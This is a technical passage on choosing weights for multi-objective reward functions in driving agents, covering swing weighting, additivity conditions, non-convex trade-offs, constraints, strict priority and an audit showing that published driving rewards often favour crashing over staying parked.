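In the first row, the team was thinking of the full range of outcomes on a street, from touching the pedestrian to leaving a gap of 3 metres. In the second, it was thinking only of the car's two options, and the same answer from the team makes the car do the opposite.

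Parnell and Trainor (2009) write in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that importance weights of this kind have no mathematical definition. In the formula they use, each measurement gets a score from 0 at the worst level of its range to 1 at the best, and the weights add up to 1. A measurement's weight is then the value of moving it from its worst level to its best. If the range of one measurement shrinks and nothing else changes, its weight must fall and the others must rise.

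Swing weighting includes the range in the question. The analyst asks the team to imagine a pass at the worst level on both measurements, 5 m/s with 1.0 metre of clearance, and to choose between improving the clearance to 1.5 metres and improving the speed to 12 m/s. The preferred improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the team rates the other one against it. Parnell and Trainor quote a version of this question from the 1976 textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

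If the team gives 100 points to the full half-metre range of clearance and 60 to the full 7 m/s range of speed, the weights are 200 points per metre and 8.6 points per m/s. A metre of clearance is then worth about 23 m/s of speed, so the car slows down. Under the original weights of 10 and 1, the full range of clearance is worth 5 points and the full range of speed is worth 7. A designer who saw those two figures would know that speed counts for more than clearance over these ranges.

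People don't reliably adjust their weights for the range unless somebody makes them. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking for weights in two experiments and found that when people stated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that under both methods it tested, people adjusted their weights, but by less than the theory requires.

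Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) offer a more charitable explanation of this behaviour in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*. They suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their answer when the list of options changes slightly. However, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges* found that weights based on such an intuitive range were no better than the others, which suggests that analysts cannot rely on it.

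Training doesn't fully solve the problem. Parnell and Trainor's students at the US Military Academy would say they understood swing weights and then go back to judging importance. Parnell and Trainor therefore designed a grid on which a team first places each measurement, with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side. A measurement in the top corner might get 100 points and one in the bottom corner 1. The US Army used such a grid to rank about 100 installations for the base closures of 2005, and three experienced analysts needed several hours to define its rows and columns. The grid also records a reason for every weight, which a bare list like (10, 1) doesn't.

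Another way is to ask for the exchange rate directly. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office. One candidate is 20 minutes from home and close to 70% of the clients. The analyst asks what share of clients would have to be nearby to make up for a 25-minute commute, and the consultant says 78%. When the analyst repeats the question starting from 78%, the consultant says 88%. Five minutes are worth 8 percentage points at first and 10 later, because each extra client nearby matters a little less.

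No single weight can reproduce both answers, so the designer needs a new measurement, as with the gap beyond 2 metres. Here, the new measurement is the percentage converted using a curve that rises as much from 70 to 78 as from 78 to 88.

### When adding up is valid

Curves help only if the value of each measurement can stand on its own. An additive utility for the town car has the form

u = u₁(clearance) + u₂(speed)

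where each part may be a curve. A goal vector is the special case in which both are straight lines. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, set out when a person's preferences fit an additive formula if the outcomes are certain. With three or more measurements, the trade-offs within any group of them must not depend on the levels of the others.

Road grip is an obvious third measurement for the car, and it breaks the rule because the trade-off between clearance and speed depends on it. Most drivers would give up more speed for an extra half-metre of clearance on ice than on a dry road.

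With only two measurements, there is no third one to hold fixed, and additivity needs a further condition on the trade-offs. Suppose that widening the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 metres is worth slowing from 12 to 9 m/s, and also worth slowing from 9 to 7. If widening it from 1.5 to 2.2 metres is also worth slowing from 12 to 9, it must be worth slowing from 9 to 7 too. Otherwise the same widening would have two different values, and no pair of curves could fit the trade-offs.

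Clearance and speed fail an even simpler test, which is that the preferred speed must not depend on the clearance. Most people would rather have the car pass at 12 m/s than at 5 m/s when there are 3 metres to spare, but prefer 5 m/s when there is only half a metre. An additive formula can't represent this preference. The clearance term u₁ is the same for both speeds and cancels out, so if 12 m/s is better at one clearance, it is better at all of them. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish, a preference that can't be described by adding a score for the wine to a score for the main course.

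They add that many authors blame such failures on a poor choice of measurements. That seems right for the car, because speed stands for both the passengers' progress and the force with which the car would hit someone. The designer could measure progress separately and have the car predict the pedestrian's risk of injury from clearance, speed and grip together. Predicting that risk would be the hard part, but it is much easier to believe that a given amount of progress is worth the same amount of risk on dry roads and icy ones.

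Preferences that pass the test can still mislead a designer who scores each measurement separately. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length in years. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so an additive formula exists. If an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, the person naturally says 0.6.

The right answer for the additive formula is 0.447. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 to go from 0.2 to 0.447, and another 40, again starting from 50, to go from 0.447 to 1.0. An analyst who uses 0.6 and scores the years in the same way adds quantities that the person multiplies, and may rank the options wrongly. Smith and Dyer say that almost nobody in practice asks the question in the careful form, because it is so hard to answer.

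They recommend checking whether an improvement in one measurement is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. An extra half-metre of clearance matters more when the car passes at 12 m/s than at 5 m/s, so a designer who asks people about clearance alone will get a different value curve depending on the speed they have in mind.

### Adding up under risk

A car can't predict exactly how a manoeuvre will turn out, and this uncertainty makes the conditions stricter. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, distinguishes preferences between certain outcomes from preferences between gambles. A measurement is *utility independent* of the others if a person's choices between gambles on it stay the same whatever values the others are fixed at. At 5 m/s, somebody might accept an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 metres of clearance rather than a certain 0.9. At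 12 m/s the same person might well refuse, in which case clearance isn't utility independent of speed.

Even utility independence doesn't guarantee that utility can be written as a sum. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) describes a stronger condition, *additive independence*, under which a person cares only about the odds on each measurement separately, not about which values occur together. In the paper's example, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. Health is better than illness whether or not the person is rich, and health and wealth are each utility independent of the other.

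In one gamble, all four combinations of health and wealth are equally likely, and the average utility is 2. In another, the person has an even chance of getting both or neither, and the average is 2.5. No sum of a health score and a wealth score could produce that difference, because both gambles give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

The same test works on the street. Suppose two driving programs each leave 1.5 metres half the time and 0.5 metres the other half, and each drives at 12 m/s half the time and at 5 m/s the other half. They differ only in which speed goes with which clearance:

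| Program | Half the time | Total | Other half | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows when close | 1.5 m at 12 m/s | 27 | 0.5 m at 5 m/s | 10 | 18.5 |
| Speeds when close | 1.5 m at 5 m/s | 20 | 0.5 m at 12 m/s | 17 | 18.5 |

Any sensible person would choose the first program. The weighted sum rates the two programs equally whatever the weights, because they have the same average clearance and the same average speed. Curves wouldn't help. They would change the value assigned to 0.5 metres or to 12 m/s, but each of these measurements would still occur as often in one program as in the other.

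The network in an agent like Dosovitskiy and Koltun's learns by reducing squared errors, so it tends to predict the average outcome. For both programs, it would predict 1.0 metre and 8.5 m/s. No formula could separate the programs using these two averages, because they don't show which speed goes with which clearance. The designer has to define a measurement that combines speed and clearance, such as the number of seconds the car spends above 5 m/s within a metre of a pedestrian, which the network can then predict and the designer can weight.

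### Charging twice for the same damage

When new measurements are added, two of them may cover the same outcome. A common case is a penalty for collisions alongside a penalty for repair costs. Knox and colleagues include such redundancy among their eight checks for reward functions, as a warning sign to investigate further.

Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 100 points for a car scraping a bollard, with 60 points for the £600 repair and 40 for the trouble to everyone involved. Later, a colleague adds running costs, which include repairs, to the measurements, at a penalty of 1 point per £10. The total penalty for the same scrape is now 160 points, because it includes the repair twice.

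The double charge makes the car more careful to avoid damage, but it also changes the exchange rate between damage and everything else. Suppose the car is passing between a pedestrian and a bollard. It can leave the pedestrian 1.5 metres and accept a 4% chance of scraping the bollard, or leave 1.0 metre and be sure to miss the bollard. The speed is the same either way, and the extra half-metre is worth 5 points. With the original penalty, the risk of a scrape subtracts 4 points on average, so the car leaves the pedestrian 1.5 metres. With the double charge, the risk subtracts 6.4 points, so the car passes half a metre closer to the pedestrian to avoid scraping the bollard.

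The designer can fix this by making each measurement cover a separate loss. Running costs then include the repair, and the collision penalty drops to the remaining 40 points.

Measurements can be correlated without being redundant. Clearance is closely related to the predicted chance of hitting the pedestrian, but a close pass also frightens people the car never touches. If the collision penalty covers injury, the weight on clearance should cover only fright. A designer who sets it high enough to cover injury as well counts the same danger twice, and may end up with a car that drives very slowly.

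## Trade-offs that no fixed weights can express

Fixed weights make an extra metre of clearance worth the same amount of speed everywhere. Because of this, a car may be unable to make two choices that both look obvious. On the town street, the car should slow down for the pedestrian, which takes a clearance weight above 14 if speed has a weight of 1. Now suppose the same car is on a main road, and the nearest pedestrian is on a footpath across a field. The car can keep its speed and pass at 25 m/s with 40 metres of clearance, or take a slow detour that gives 43 metres at 5 m/s. If the clearance weight is g, the totals are

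Keep speed: 40g + 25

Take the detour: 43g + 5

The car keeps its speed only if 3g is less than 20, so g must be below 6.7. Since g must also be above 14, no weights produce both choices if the weight on speed is positive. Weights of −10 on clearance and −1 on speed do produce both, but they reward the car for driving slowly and close to people.

As on the country lane, the designer can cap the measurement so that only the first 2 metres count. A weight of 20 then works in both places:

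| Place | Option | Clearance | Clearance that counts | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Keep speed | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 12 m/s | 32 |
| Street | Slow down | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 5 m/s | **35** |
| Main road | Keep speed | 40 m | 2 m | 25 m/s | **65** |
| Main road | Take the detour | 43 m | 2 m | 5 m/s | 45 |

The weight is now easy to choose, but the designer has to decide how much room is enough. With this cap, the car would also score 65 for passing a pedestrian at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of only 2 metres. Under the Highway Code, drivers should leave 2 metres and keep to a low speed, so the cap should probably rise with speed, and someone has to work out by how much.

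A cap works here because the car can apply it to each prediction before weighting it, but some curves apply only to a long-run average. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the example of communication hardware that ages more than twice as fast when it transmits twice as often. The extra wear depends on the overall rate, so the designer can't assign a fixed amount of it to each message. Standard methods also rely on adding up a score step by step, which doesn't work when the formula applies a curve to the average.

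### Arriving without a crash

Suppose a ride service measures progress as the share of the route the car completes. One policy always stops halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, so they score the same whatever weight progress has. Knox and colleagues, who devised this example, say they would much rather use the service that cancels.

They suggest basing the measurement on how much being dropped off at each point is worth to the passenger. This value is usually lowest far from both the start and the destination. For example, the designer could assign values of 0 at the start, −0.5 halfway and 1 at the destination, and score each step by the change in value. The changes add up to the value where the ride ends, so the first policy averages −0.5 and the second 0.5. An ordinary learning algorithm can use these scores because they still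 add up step by step.

The right values depend on the passenger, though. Knox and colleagues imagine someone on the way to a drug store, who may need urgent medicine or just want a snack. The car is unlikely to know which, unless passengers can tell it that arriving matters a great deal.

A related problem arises when success means that two things happen together, such as arriving and not crashing. Knox and colleagues warn that a linear reward may be unable to express this. As with the two driving programs on the town street, a weighted sum ignores which outcomes occur together:

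| Policy | Half of its trips | The other half | Arrives | Avoids a crash | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arrives without a crash | Crashes and doesn't arrive | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | Crashes but still arrives | Doesn't crash or arrive | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Both policies get the same total, although B never has a successful trip. The designer needs a third measurement that is 1 when both things happen and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two scores for each trip, or giving one reward only when the other is earned, has the same effect.

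But the car learns the value of this measurement only when the drive ends, and Knox and colleagues note that such late feedback makes it hard to tell which earlier actions led to the result. The measurement also counts a scraped bumper and a fatal collision as the same failure, so the designer still needs a separate measurement of harm.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose training can produce three driving policies. Their average scores for safety and efficiency are (10, 0) for a car that crawls, (0, 10) for one that races and (4, 4) for a moderate driver. If safety has a weight of w and efficiency a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

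Crawler: 10w

Racer: 10(1 − w)

Moderate driver: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. The moderate driver never has the highest total. It is still Pareto-optimal, because the crawler is less efficient and the racer is less safe.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) gives nearly the same example, in which an AI system's possible responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49). It points out that the problem affects methods that take the weights as an input as well as methods trained with one fixed set. So a user who changes the weights after training can't get the moderate driver either.

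On a graph of the two scores, the moderate driver lies below the straight line between the crawler and the racer. If it scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A set of points is *convex* if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The three policies don't form a convex set, and weighted sums can't select Pareto-optimal points that lie in the resulting dents.

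### Tossing a coin

One reply is that the agent can randomize. If a car tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to crawl or race, its average scores are (5, 5), which beats the moderate driver on both scores. Mixtures like this fill in the straight lines between the policies' average scores, so the set of attainable averages becomes convex.

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that randomizing can't improve the best average score in ordinary, single-objective reinforcement learning. With several objectives, randomizing can produce combinations of scores that no deterministic policy (one that always does the same thing in the same situation) attains.

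Luo and Pappas worked out the geometry for problems with finitely many situations and actions, in which only long-run averages count. The attainable averages form a shape with flat sides, and every corner is a deterministic policy. Each Pareto-optimal corner has the best total under some set of positive weights, and all other Pareto-optimal points are mixtures of these corners. Two neighbouring corners differ in what the agent does in just one situation, so the agent only has to randomize there. To get a share b of the first policy's averages and 1 − b of the second's, it should take the first policy's action in that situation with probability

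α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that each policy spends in that situation. If these are 10% and 30%, an even mix of the averages requires the first policy's action only a quarter of the time.

However, the weights don't specify the mixture. At w = 0.5, the crawler, the racer and every mixture of the two have a weighted total of 5. At 0.49 the racer has the highest total, and at 0.51 the crawler does. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) observes that methods based on linear weights tend to return the corners for this reason. A designer who wants an average of (5, 5) has to specify the coin toss separately.

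A more basic objection is that extreme trips can average out to moderate scores without giving any passenger a moderate trip. Suppose passengers judge each trip by the lower of its two scores. The moderate driver gets 4, and the coin-tossing car gets 0 because it either crawls or races on every trip. If passengers instead take the lower of the two long-run averages, the coin-tossing car gets 5 and looks better than the moderate driver.

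The right calculation depends on who bears the consequences. Averages are reasonable for a sensor that sends thousands of similar messages. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also judges fairness by averages, and shows that mixtures can be fairer than any single deterministic policy. But the car's caution on other days doesn't protect a pedestrian who meets it when it is racing. A designer who cares about individual trips needs a measurement of the worse of each trip's two scores, and the agent then has to track both scores during the trip.

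### Where recent papers disagree

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 say that fixed weights miss good trade-offs, while others say that weights can reach them all. They disagree largely because they consider different policies. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested Q-learning, a standard method that usually ends with a deterministic policy, using 11 weight settings. It confirmed that linear weights have trouble finding solutions in the dents of the trade-off curve. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems about allocating resources, also calls weighted sums ineffective when the best trade-offs form a non-convex curve.

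This limitation is less of a concern in papers that allow randomizing or assume that the set of achievable trade-offs is convex. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people label two drives as incomparable instead of choosing between them, for instance when one is faster and the other is safer. They still use linear weights in the next step, because these recover all the best trade-offs when the set is convex. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* targets the policies that some weighting of safety, time and energy would select.

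Training can also lose trade-offs that the weights could select. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) accept that linear weights can't select trade-offs that lie in dents in the frontier. But on simulated control tasks, they also found that the objectives pushed the network in opposing directions in 36 to 53% of training steps, and that combining the objectives at the start of each update cancelled 60 to 65% of the learning signal. Their method processes each objective separately and applies the weights at the end. It found a wider range of good trade-offs than earlier methods while still using linear weights, so dents can't explain all the trade-offs those methods missed.

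### Scoring the largest shortfall

A designer can also replace the weighted sum with *Tchebycheff scoring*, which compares an outcome with an ideal point, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and counts only the largest result. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights of 1, the crawler and the racer each have a largest shortfall of 10 and the moderate driver has one of 6, so the moderate driver wins. If the agent can randomize and the formula is applied to averages, the coin-tossing car wins with a largest shortfall of 5.

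Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version:

u = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ)

Here fₖ is the average score on objective k, Iₖ the ideal score and ωₖ the weight. As τ gets smaller, the formula approaches the largest weighted shortfall. They proved that each set of positive weights leads to exactly one combination of average scores, that small changes in the weights change this combination only a little, and that every Pareto-optimal combination results from some set of weights. Their proofs cover small problems where the agent can list every situation. The neural-network version had the best average rank on eight standard tasks, measured by how much of the range of possible scores its policies covered.

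This kind of scoring has had more mixed results in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* found that the unsmoothed version did substantially better than linear weights in non-convex areas, but still missed some solutions and lost others that it had found during training. *GraphAllocBench* found that the smooth version was the most robust of the formulas it tested. Kubo and colleagues and *GraphAllocBench* both had to estimate the ideal point as training went on, because nobody knows in advance the best score an agent could reach.

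### Changing the weights during training

Kubo and colleagues still train on a weighted sum in each round. That sum's weights are the slopes of u at the current averages, so an objective that falls further behind its ideal gets more weight in the next round. The designer's weights ω stay the same throughout.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also propose changing the weights during training to handle non-convexity. They trained language models to solve maths problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They argue that fixed weights provably miss non-convex trade-offs, and that this matters especially for language models because a network's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-convex way. That dependence makes training harder, but it doesn't imply that the set of attainable scores is non-convex, because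 a language model chooses its words at random and can mix different styles of answer.

The first method multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model adds to the best trade-offs found so far. In one setting, average accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.0%, answers shortened from 701 to 619 tokens (word fragments) and clarity improved slightly. In another, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5%. The factor applies equally to all three objectives, so their relative weights never change. The second method shifts weight towards the objectives that currently contribute most to learning, and its results beat fixed weights on all three.

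Neither improvement shows that the new methods reached a point in a dent. A model that is better on all three objectives also has a higher total under the old weights, so training with those weights had stopped short of the best result. A more convincing explanation for the gains, from Lu and colleagues, is that some objectives stop improving early and training with fixed weights keeps directing effort to them.

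### When speed can never make up for safety

With strict priority, the car uses speed only to choose between equally safe options. A large enough weight on clearance can reproduce this if safety differences have a minimum size. Suppose any two clearances are either equal or differ by at least δ, and no two options differ in speed by more than E. Let speed have a weight of 1 and clearance a weight W above E/δ. If two options have equal clearance, the faster one scores higher. If their clearances differ, the safer one scores higher, because it gains at least Wδ points from clearance, which is more than E, and loses at most E points from speed.

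For example, if the car records clearance in steps of 0.1 metres and speeds differ by at most 14 m/s, any weight above 140 works. If it records clearance in steps of 1 millimetre, the weight must be above 14,000.

If clearances can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight gives clearance strict priority over speed. For any weight W, the car will give up any amount of clearance smaller than 14/W to go 14 m/s faster. With a weight of 140,000, for example, it would give up a twentieth of a millimetre, losing 7 points to gain 14. Few people would object to that, so perhaps they don't want strict priority for clearance. The argument matters more for something like the risk of a fatal crash, where a designer may mean that no gain in speed justifies any added risk.

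Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that when developers train a language model on a single reward that adds up helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer can make up for a serious safety violation. Where a requirement is absolute, they call for giving it strict priority or treating it as a constraint. They also tested four models on 91 difficult prompts and judged that only 13.7% of the answers handled the difficulty properly. But the test didn't compare models trained with different scoring rules, so it can't show that adding up the scores caused the failures.

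### Limits instead of weights

A constraint sets how much risk is acceptable, and the agent maximizes efficiency within that limit. With the three driving policies, requiring safety to be at least 4 excludes the racer. The moderate driver is the more efficient of the remaining two, so the agent chooses that compromise, which no set of weights could make it do.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same point for a continuous choice. The agent sets x anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees and tries to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. One can think of cos x as delay and sin x as risk. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees, where the delay is 0.87. With a fixed weight c on risk, the agent instead minimizes

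cos x + c sin x

This curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends, and the agent never chooses 30 degrees. The total is 1 at 0 degrees and c at 90. If c is below 1, the agent accepts the maximum risk, and if c is above 1, it accepts the maximum delay.

A common way to train with a constraint is to let the optimizer find the weight. This weight is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ. It usually starts at 0, and after each step the program updates it:

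λ ← max(0, λ + η(risk − limit))

where η sets how fast it moves. The weight on risk grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks once the agent has room to spare. Fixed weights are the special case in which η is 0.

In a convex problem, a designer who knew the final value of λ in advance could use it as a fixed weight, because the constrained solution also has the best weighted total. This doesn't work in the example with x, where the correct multiplier is 0.58 but a fixed weight of 0.58 sends the agent to 90 degrees. The basic update doesn't settle on an answer either, so Ramirez and colleagues had to damp it. The damped version found the right x at every limit they tested.

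Even in convex problems, a limit can be easier to choose than a weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, across six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target, but 15 of 20 values of η did when they used the multiplier. The classifier trained with the multiplier reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run, while the multiplier added only about 5% to the training time.

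They also argue that limits make developers more accountable. If a company raises the permitted risk, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty weight can also allow more risk, but it can look like routine tuning.

The designer has to decide whether the limit applies to the average or to every trip. If the rule is that average safety must be at least 4 and the car can randomize, it can crawl on 40% of trips and race on the other 60%. Its average scores are then (4, 6), which meet the limit and beat the moderate driver on efficiency, even though the car scores 0 on safety on most trips. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to every trip.

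A constraint also doesn't reward the car for being safer than the limit, so the car will use up the rest of the permitted risk to go even a little faster. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for things people are willing to trade off. They add that an agent may meet a limit in training and still break it in new conditions.

Sometimes no option meets the limit. If a pedestrian steps out 1 metre from the car, a rule that requires 2 metres at all times doesn't determine which available manoeuvre is least bad. During training, a limit that the agent can never meet makes the multiplier grow without end, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning sign. The designer then has to relax the limit or specify what the agent should do when it can't be met.

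### Putting the objectives in order

Strict-priority methods compare options on the most important objective first, so they can always pick a best available option, even when none is good. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) tests one such method on a simulated delivery robot. The robot should keep off people's lawns, but not if that means driving at a kerb it can't climb. An existing neural network proposes 16 short paths at a time. The method adjusts each path to reduce the distance on grass, with corrections where needed so that the risk from steps and kerbs doesn't rise. It then keeps only the paths with nearly the lowest risk and, among those, the ones that cross nearly the least grass. Progress towards the goal is the third priority.

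Jia and How compared this with weighted sums on 60 deliveries, which they repeated three times. Every delivery had a route that used only pavement, but in 55 cases the straight line to the door crossed a lawn. They tried 12 settings for the weighted sum on seven of the deliveries and ran the best three on all 60.

| Method | Deliveries completed (of 60) | Distance on lawn | Deliveries with no lawn | Failures at a step or kerb | Distance driven |
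|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Strict priority | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

Jia and How attribute the gap to differences between deliveries. A long route can build up far more lawn cost than a short one, so a weight that keeps the objectives in priority order on one delivery may not do so on the next. Similarly, the designer in the proof above had to know E in advance. But the strict-priority robot did better on both objectives, which would not happen if the weighted-sum robot had fully optimized its sum, so some of the gain probably comes from how the method searches for paths.

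When the penalties stayed within a similar range, weights worked about as well as strict priority. On a set of tasks for a robot arm, strict priority succeeded 81% of the time and a tuned weighted sum 78%, and Jia and How don't claim an advantage for either. But the weights were harder to set. In another test, an arm had to move a rod between obstacles along a requested route. Of eight weights from 0 to 1,000, the weighted sum reached full success only with a weight of 1, while strict priority reached it with every setting from 0.1 upwards. In a simple simulation with walls and a lawn, weights of 30 on the walls and 3 on the lawn worked about as well as strict priority. With the lawn weight raised to 10, the path went into a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

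Strict priority made the delivery robot drive about 9 metres farther per trip. Three deliveries also failed because the robot entered an area that looked safe but was a dead end, and it couldn't get back onto the pavement.

A more general drawback is that lower-priority objectives may never affect the choice. If the car on the main road puts uncapped clearance first, it takes the detour to gain 3 metres of clearance, however slow the detour is. Two predicted clearances are almost never exactly equal, so speed would almost never matter. Capping clearance at 2 metres also helps here, because both options then tie on clearance and the car can choose the faster one.

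Jia and How use tolerances instead, treating paths as equal if their risk is within 0.1 of the lowest. This lets lower-priority objectives count, but it can make choices depend on options that the robot doesn't take. Suppose path B has a risk of 0.08 and path C a risk of 0.16, and C crosses less lawn. If these are the only two paths, they count as equally risky and the robot takes C. If a third path becomes available that has no risk but crosses a lot of lawn, C is no longer within 0.1 of the lowest risk, and the robot switches to B.

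## Choosing weights for driving agents

Designers of driving agents have mostly set the weights by adjusting them until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues documented this in a review of 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on driving agents trained by reinforcement learning. They included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected driving venues. Of the ten papers they examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, so they requested the details missing from the other nine. The agents were research prototypes and the review is now dated, but no audit of similar scope seems to have covered newer systems.

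### Crashing halfway or staying parked

In their ordering test, Knox and colleagues used published reward functions to compare the total score for a car that stays parked with the total for one that sets off and crashes halfway to its destination. Hardly anyone would dispute that staying parked is better. They excluded one of the ten papers because its simulated cars couldn't collide. Seven of the other nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

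One of the seven comes from a roundabout agent that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka built in 2019. Ten times a second, the car gets 1 point for each metre per second of speed, up to 5 m/s, and loses 0.1 points for the time that has passed. It loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres and used the paper's time limit of 50 seconds:

| Drive | Speed | Time | Collision and leaving the lane | Total |
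|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Crashes halfway | 625 | −12.5 | −11 | **601.5** |
| Arrives | 1,250 | −25 | 0 | **1,225** |

The collision penalty of 10 is a hundred times the time penalty for one step, but it cancels only about a fifth of a second's worth of speed points, because the car collects those ten times a second and collides only once. The car loses more by missing the second half of the route, so it still scores better if it can avoid crashing. Even when a crash is certain, staying parked would score higher than driving only if the collision penalty were above 661.5.

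CARLA, the driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Koltun and others released in 2017, came with a test agent whose reward function had the same flaw. The agent gets 1 point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' account, it loses 2 points for ending up entirely in the other lane and 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. An agent that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores 501, compared with 0 for one that stays parked.

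Penalties for standing still can produce the same result. A 2020 agent by Wang and colleagues loses 50 points for running out of time, the same as for a collision, and also loses points every second it is below its target speed. Over a six-minute time limit, the parked car scores −3,711 points, compared with 175 for the one that crashes.

Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths or speeds for several papers, but they expect other assumptions would lead to the same conclusions because the margins are so wide. One of the seven reward functions comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

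### The crash rate behind a penalty

The other two reward functions put the three drives in the right order, with arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. They could still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated the *indifference point*, which is the share p of trips that must succeed for driving and staying parked to have the same average score:

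G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crashes)) / (G(arrives) − G(crashes))

Suppose staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −90. Driving and staying parked then have the same average score when the probability of arriving is p = 90/100 = 0.9, or one crash in ten trips. Even though the penalty for crashing is nine times the reward for arriving, a car that crashes on one trip in eleven still gets a higher average score by driving than by staying parked.

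To compare reward functions with different routes, Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The 0.5 is there because the trip that ends in a crash covers half the route. With 1 km routes, the example allows one crash every 9.5 km.

Two reward functions passed the ordering test. One is from Isele and colleagues' 2018 agent for crossing intersections, and the other is from LeTS-Drive, which Cai and colleagues built in 2019 to drive through crowds.

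| Agent | Parked | Arrives | Crashes | p | Route | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | −1 | 0.8 | −10.1 | 0.835 | 20 m | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −31.4 | −2,342 | 0.962 | 40 m | 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as LeTS-Drive's score for a crash, but their value of p matches the −2,342 that its formula gives.)

The paper then compares these distances with police-reported crashes in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and the paper estimates that being drunk multiplies their risk by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as those of the drunk teenager, who would therefore crash roughly once every 2,000 km.

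The comparison is rough because LeTS-Drive moves through crowds at about 5 km/h on maps 40 metres across. Any contact also counts as a collision, whereas drivers don't report every bump to the police. These differences might explain part of the 2,000-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

Good training can make a car much safer than its reward function requires, because the car gains points whenever it avoids a collision, so the indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash. The indifference point matters when driving is dangerous whatever the car does, as on an icy night. Many human drivers stay at home in such weather, but a car that maximized any of these nine scores would set out.

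### A learner that won't move

If arriving scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and routes are 1 km long, a penalty strict enough to match the drunk teenager is about −20,000 per crash. To match a sober driver of the same age, who by these estimates drives about 75,000 km per crash, the penalty has to be about −750,000.

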